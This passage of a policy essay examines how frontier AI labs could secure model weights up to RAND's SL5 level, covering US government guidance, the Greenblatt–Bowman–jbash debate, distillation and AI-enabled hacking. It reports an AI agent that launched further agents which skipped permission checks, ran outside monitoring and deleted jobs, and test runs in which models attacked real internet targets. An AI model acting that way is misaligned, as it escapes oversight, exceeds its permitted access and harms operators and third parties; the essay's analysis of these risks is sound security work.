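By late 2026 the US government had begun to write guidance but had not fully adopted any of these proposals. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan (2025) called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but it doesn't oblige private labs to do anything. The call appears in a section on facilities for the military and intelligence agencies, so it was aimed first at the government's own use of AI.

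The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. For example, they don't sufficiently cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training to recover from failures. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy that a thief could take. The foundation recommended overlays, the method the SL5 Task Force uses.

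NIST first responded with a draft, SP 800-239, published on 27 July. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and identify where the threats differ. They list model theft and insiders among the main dangers, and warn that AI agents can also act as insiders. They note that some high-security centres can limit how fast data enters and leaves, but they do not specify what the limit should be.

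The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, power and cooling, personnel, and most supply chain questions to a related initiative. Those areas include several measures that the SL5 Task Force thinks labs must start earliest. The draft offers analysis and basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines, so a lab could follow all of it and remain far from SL5.

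NIST (2026) included higher security levels on the agenda for its workshop on 22 and 23 July. It scheduled a RAND talk on an SL3 standard and a talk by Thiergart on the SL5 overlay. Another SL5 speaker was to present an adaptation of the rules for secure government rooms, and CAISI was to present a data centre security framework. These invitations show official interest, but they do not mean that NIST adopted either standard.

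President Trump had also told agencies in a June memo to seek deeper partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The memo doesn't by itself require labs to give agencies access.

None of these measures obliges a private lab to reach SL5, or any other RAND level. SP 800-239 is voluntary for organisations outside government, and its public comment period ended only in September. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST guidance can become binding through federal contracts. That has already happened with SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on. A finished version could therefore bind labs that sell to government, much like the federal authorisation that Mitch and colleagues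 describe.

Some advocates want the president to move faster. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 30 November 2026) argues that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

### Objections to government control

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow even rich developers, shut out smaller ones and help foreign competitors. Nevo replies that developing security tools doesn't slow anyone down until a lab has to use them. That is a good defence of the research programme, but operating at SL5 would still slow a lab down. Public money could pay for the building, but researchers there would face similar restrictions and delays, because a government-owned site would need much the same isolation as a private one.

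Government protection could concentrate power, because a government that guarded the most capable models could also decide who used them and for what. The US government already has considerable power over access, as it showed in June 2026. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The two sides then negotiated in private for 18 days.

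Warner is a Democrat and a critic of the administration, but the worldwide shutdown itself is not in dispute. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has since said the government would use export controls and other executive tools against companies that refused to cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

Aschenbrenner replies that the private alternative is worse. The head of a company with superintelligence could have enormous power with few checks, while a government answers to courts, elections and a legislature. The June order weakens this reply, because officials acted first and negotiated in private afterwards. But it also weakens the case for keeping labs private as a protection against state power, since the government shut off two models without owning a data centre or holding any weights. The terms of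 a partnership probably matter more than who owns the data centre. Nevo's plan could let the government guard the site while a company kept legal control of its model, but Nevo doesn't propose such terms.

**Insecure government systems.** IAPS acknowledges that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. The objection seemed to grow stronger on 11 June 2026, when Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

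Later reporting supports a weaker claim. An official speaking anonymously told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and that the model found certain vulnerabilities within hours (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, WGAU, 2026). That did not mean it could exploit them as quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

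Shashank Joshi, who had repeated Warner's remark in *The Economist*, warned readers not to take it literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, he thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out those caveats. The test was also an authorised exercise, not an outside attack. The test is good evidence that AI can quickly find flaws in classified systems, but not that Mythos could have taken over nearly all of them.

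Even if only the weaker claim is true, moving weights into a government facility would not automatically make them safe. But the labs aren't a secure alternative today. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports ratings at or just below SL3. Nevo's plan partly addresses the concern about government facilities with a small pilot, which would let state attackers test the design before the government spent tens of billions on it. The Mythos exercise was a test of this kind, and it gave officials a chance to fix the flaws it found.

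Government would also need enough skilled people. Nevo gives CISA a large role in auditing software, screening staff and controlling access. Senator Mark Warner's office reported in *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026) that the agency had lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, mostly senior career officials. If CISA couldn't spare the staff to help a lab, the government's legal powers and secret intelligence would be of limited use to that lab.

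## Where the views part: how soon, how far off, and whether any defence would hold

Bowman and his critics disagree about when a lab will first need SL5. The choice between private preparation and a government programme depends partly on that date, because both would take years. There is less disagreement about how secure the labs are now, because Anthropic concedes most of the criticism of its own security. The deepest disagreement is about whether even SL5 would stop a determined state.

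### When a lab would first need SL5

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped popularise upload limits, argued in reply to *The Checklist* that Bowman's plan would bring in the strongest security too late. He thinks a lab needs at least SL5 once its AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive. A model could do that well before it was broadly superhuman, and anyone who stole it would get the same help with research.

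Greenblatt reads Bowman a little harshly. He takes Bowman to assume that nobody needs this protection until models reach ASL-5, but Bowman sets the goal for Chapter 2, when TAI first appears. They still disagree about the early part of that chapter. Bowman thinks ASL-4 security will probably be enough for early TAI, and he expects AI to speed up research very significantly in this period without setting off an intelligence explosion. Greenblatt expects AI that can replace human AI researchers to speed up AI research more than tenfold. If he is right, a state would already have good reason to mount a top-priority operation to steal weights that a lab guards at roughly SL4.

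Bowman's main reason for waiting is that going beyond ASL-4 to SL5 would slow the surge of safety research he is counting on from early TAI. Greenblatt accepts that SL5 would be a large burden, especially if a lab adopted it in a hurry, but he expects sales to matter less by then and national security more. He also thinks the urgency could fade. If powerful AI arrived soon, he saw perhaps a 40% chance that algorithmic progress would slow so much that better software hardly mattered.

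Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, offers some evidence of how close his trigger is. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software, and the company thinks AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Writing a large share of the code doesn't necessarily produce a large gain in productivity. If AI did half of a team's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the team would get through twice as much. For a fivefold gain, AI would have to do 80% of the work.

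*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), describes CoBench, an Anthropic test that measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems the company's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic keeps for internal use, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. It still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

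Anthropic's policy could trigger later than Greenblatt wants. Its threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this means overall progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all progress comes from more computing power and half from better software. If fivefold productivity only doubled the pace of software progress, because researchers still had to wait for chips, overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The lab would then have passed Greenblatt's trigger but not Anthropic's. Even at its own threshold, Anthropic recommends something near SL4.

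Greenblatt has the better argument about the trigger, because what a thief gains depends on what the model can do, whatever level the developer assigns it. Anthropic says its research had probably not reached that trigger in July 2026. But the company also sees early signs of acceleration, so a lab can't count on having until 2028 or 2029, when the SL5 Task Force wants the option to be ready.

### How well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights now

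On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that both companies were at or just below SL3. Faisal attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both labs' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Reuters could not independently verify the story.

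Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can't see how well a control works in practice. But Anthropic itself says in its August Risk Report that its protections don't extend to state attackers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the appendix on weights says the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws are out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of protecting against them.

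The newspaper's rating is plausible for Anthropic because SL3 covers insiders whom ASL-3 excludes. For OpenAI, the rating is based on the newspaper's sources and Rosen's judgement.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, and lists of permitted software. Several resemble milder versions of the SL5 draft's requirements, but none is an air gap. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell where the weak points are.

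One incident in the Risk Report suggests how far Anthropic is from SL5. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring. Anthropic noticed only because one of these agents deleted many jobs. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its offline monitoring still does not cover all staff or all use of sensitive clusters.

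The trend is not encouraging either. In May 2025 Anthropic said its first ASL-3 measures were meant to protect against non-state attackers. Fifteen months later it was still aiming to stop the same class of attacker, though by then it had Model 2 to protect. The labs are making some effort. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has moonshot projects.

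Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to become harder because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, AI capabilities improve faster than defences, and theft becomes more attractive as the company closes other ways of copying its models. The remaining two levels are also a bigger step than the number suggests, because RAND's OC5 attacker has a hundred times the staff and a thousand times the budget of the OC3 attacker that SL3 is meant to stop.

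### Could SL5 stop a top-priority operation?

In a separate online discussion of AI safety plans, Greenblatt said he wanted SL5 to mean an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. A pseudonymous commenter, jbash, who had worked in formal security, replied that no measure would achieve this except never creating the weights.

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. At first jbash took "top-priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities overall, alongside regime survival. Greenblatt meant one of the state's three highest-priority cyber operations in a given year, and quoted RAND's definition of OC5. The clarification did little to change jbash's view that it was unreasonable to expect anyone to protect "a file that's in use" against such an attacker for two years.

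jbash had several reasons. RAND's measures leave out many standard espionage techniques. Security levels also tend to treat security as the enforcement of a policy, and a lab that enforced its policy perfectly could still have written the wrong policy. Above all, jbash didn't believe that anyone would adopt the measures. In jbash's experience, organisations that asked for high assurance refused the only steps that would deliver it, then put in a weak substitute and called it equivalent.

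The last point is the most telling, because anyone can check it against what labs and standard-setters do. The SL5 Task Force's draft keeps the isolation that jbash expected labs to reject, which counts against the prediction, though no lab has yet adopted the draft. The draft also relies on private substitutes for several government resources. Unlike the organisations jbash complained about, the task force admits that these substitutes may be weaker. jbash offered experience but no data on whether the full set of measures would work. RAND's 32 experts couldn't settle the question either, and some agreed with jbash.

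Meeting Greenblatt's target would still leave a lot of risk, since it implies a chance of theft of roughly 5% to 11% a year. If five labs held comparable models, each met the target, and each faced a separate operation with an independent chance of success, the chance that at least one lost its weights within two years would be between 41% and 67%. Greenblatt doesn't claim that his target is safe. In his reply to Bowman, he said that reaching SL5, followed by stronger security within a year, would get most of the benefit, and suggested that a responsible policy might require a chance of theft below 5%.

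### Does stronger AI help attackers or defenders more?

Both sides of that argument assumed that skilled attacks need skilled people. Anthropic's research on misuse, as CyberScoop describes it, weakens that assumption. In one operation, a lead AI agent divided the work among others, and a single workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. In a breach linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, AI agents did nearly all the work. The breach yielded more than 2,100 access tokens, covering over 40 corporate accounts on Microsoft's cloud, within about 34 hours. Another attack went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

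These cases involved company cloud accounts, which are nothing like an SL5 facility, so they don't show that AI could break into one. But RAND's attacker classes tie skill to money and staff, and that link is weakening for the software part of an attack.

Governments are targets too. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI tool, Artex, to enter sensitive networks of the CIA and FBI. Sabin's *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter about the danger.

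Defenders can use the same models as attackers and can start earlier. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release and gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software. A tester in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026).

On ordinary networks connected to the internet, the evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers have the advantage, because they need only one flaw while the owner has to find and fix them all. A Weight Enclave is easier to defend. It blocks all software by default, so there is much less code to attack, and the lab can have its best models examine every program before allowing it in. An outside AI also can't reach an air-gapped machine unless a person, a supplier or a device carries something in. Cheap AI attacks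 therefore strengthen the case for isolating the weights over adding more controls to a connected network.

But an SL5 lab would also be running powerful models inside its enclave, which has to contain them as well as keep intruders out. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, with safeguards removed and internet access deliberately granted. According to ai.rud.is, the models took action against real targets on the internet in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the most serious was an attempted attack on an open-source project's supply chain.

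### Ways to gain from a model without its weights

A state that can't copy the weights has other options, and SL5 affects them unequally:

| Route | What the rival gets | What the rival still needs | What SL5 does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The exact model | Computing power to run it | Blocks or slows it; this is its purpose |
| Distillation | An imitation of some abilities | A base model, computing power for training, many answers | Nothing for a model on sale, a great deal for one kept inside |
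| Using the lab's own copy | Answers, for as long as access lasts | A way into the service | Restricts who can connect |
| Taking algorithmic secrets | Methods | Training data and computing power | Helps in part, since staff can remember them |

Distillation is already common. The NSA, CISA and the FBI warned about it in September 2026, and CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused seven China-based labs of it since February, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes one case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, so it happens to the strongest models too.

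Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and gets a real improvement in coding, cyber-offence or biology. Its defences hide detail that a rival could train on. Claude's customers see only a summary of its reasoning, and for Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases the text Claude writes between steps of a task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained base models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and cyber skills, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass.

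Weight security still matters despite distillation, because a rival can distil only a model it can query, and customers can't query Model 2. SL5 is designed for a model like this, which a lab uses for its own research and doesn't sell. Defending against distillation also makes weight security more important, because it gives a state more reason to steal the weights.

An attacker may also use the lab's copy of a model instead of stealing the weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks but got no weights. Greenblatt worries about a more serious version, in which a foreign state does weapons research on the lab's own computers, and he wants strong protection against it soon after SL5.

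Algorithmic secrets are the hardest to contain, which is why RAND gave them separate security levels. Greenblatt read Bowman's plan as in effect accepting that capable attackers would eventually steal them. A rival with the secrets but not the weights would still have to pay for a full training run, but that may be only a modest obstacle for a state with plenty of chips.

### What cost and delay are worth

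If no defence is certain, a lab can still make theft take a lot of time and resources. Even a leading state can run only a handful of OC5 operations, so if robbing a lab requires one, the state has to give up another of its most important targets. Delay also helps because the stolen model may be out of date by the time the thief has it. jbash objected to an 80% to 90% chance of success over two years, and that objection mostly doesn't apply to this argument.

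jbash would rather plan for the aftermath of a theft, while doubting that labs would do so, since they would first have to admit that their defences will probably fail. The two approaches fit together reasonably well. Each month of delay gives governments and companies more time to fix the software that a stolen model could attack.

Delay helps less, though, once a model can do AI research. A stolen copy of an ordinary model falls behind as the lab trains new ones, but a copy that can replace researchers could help the thief build more advanced models. Even an old copy might therefore let a state with enough computing power start to catch up.
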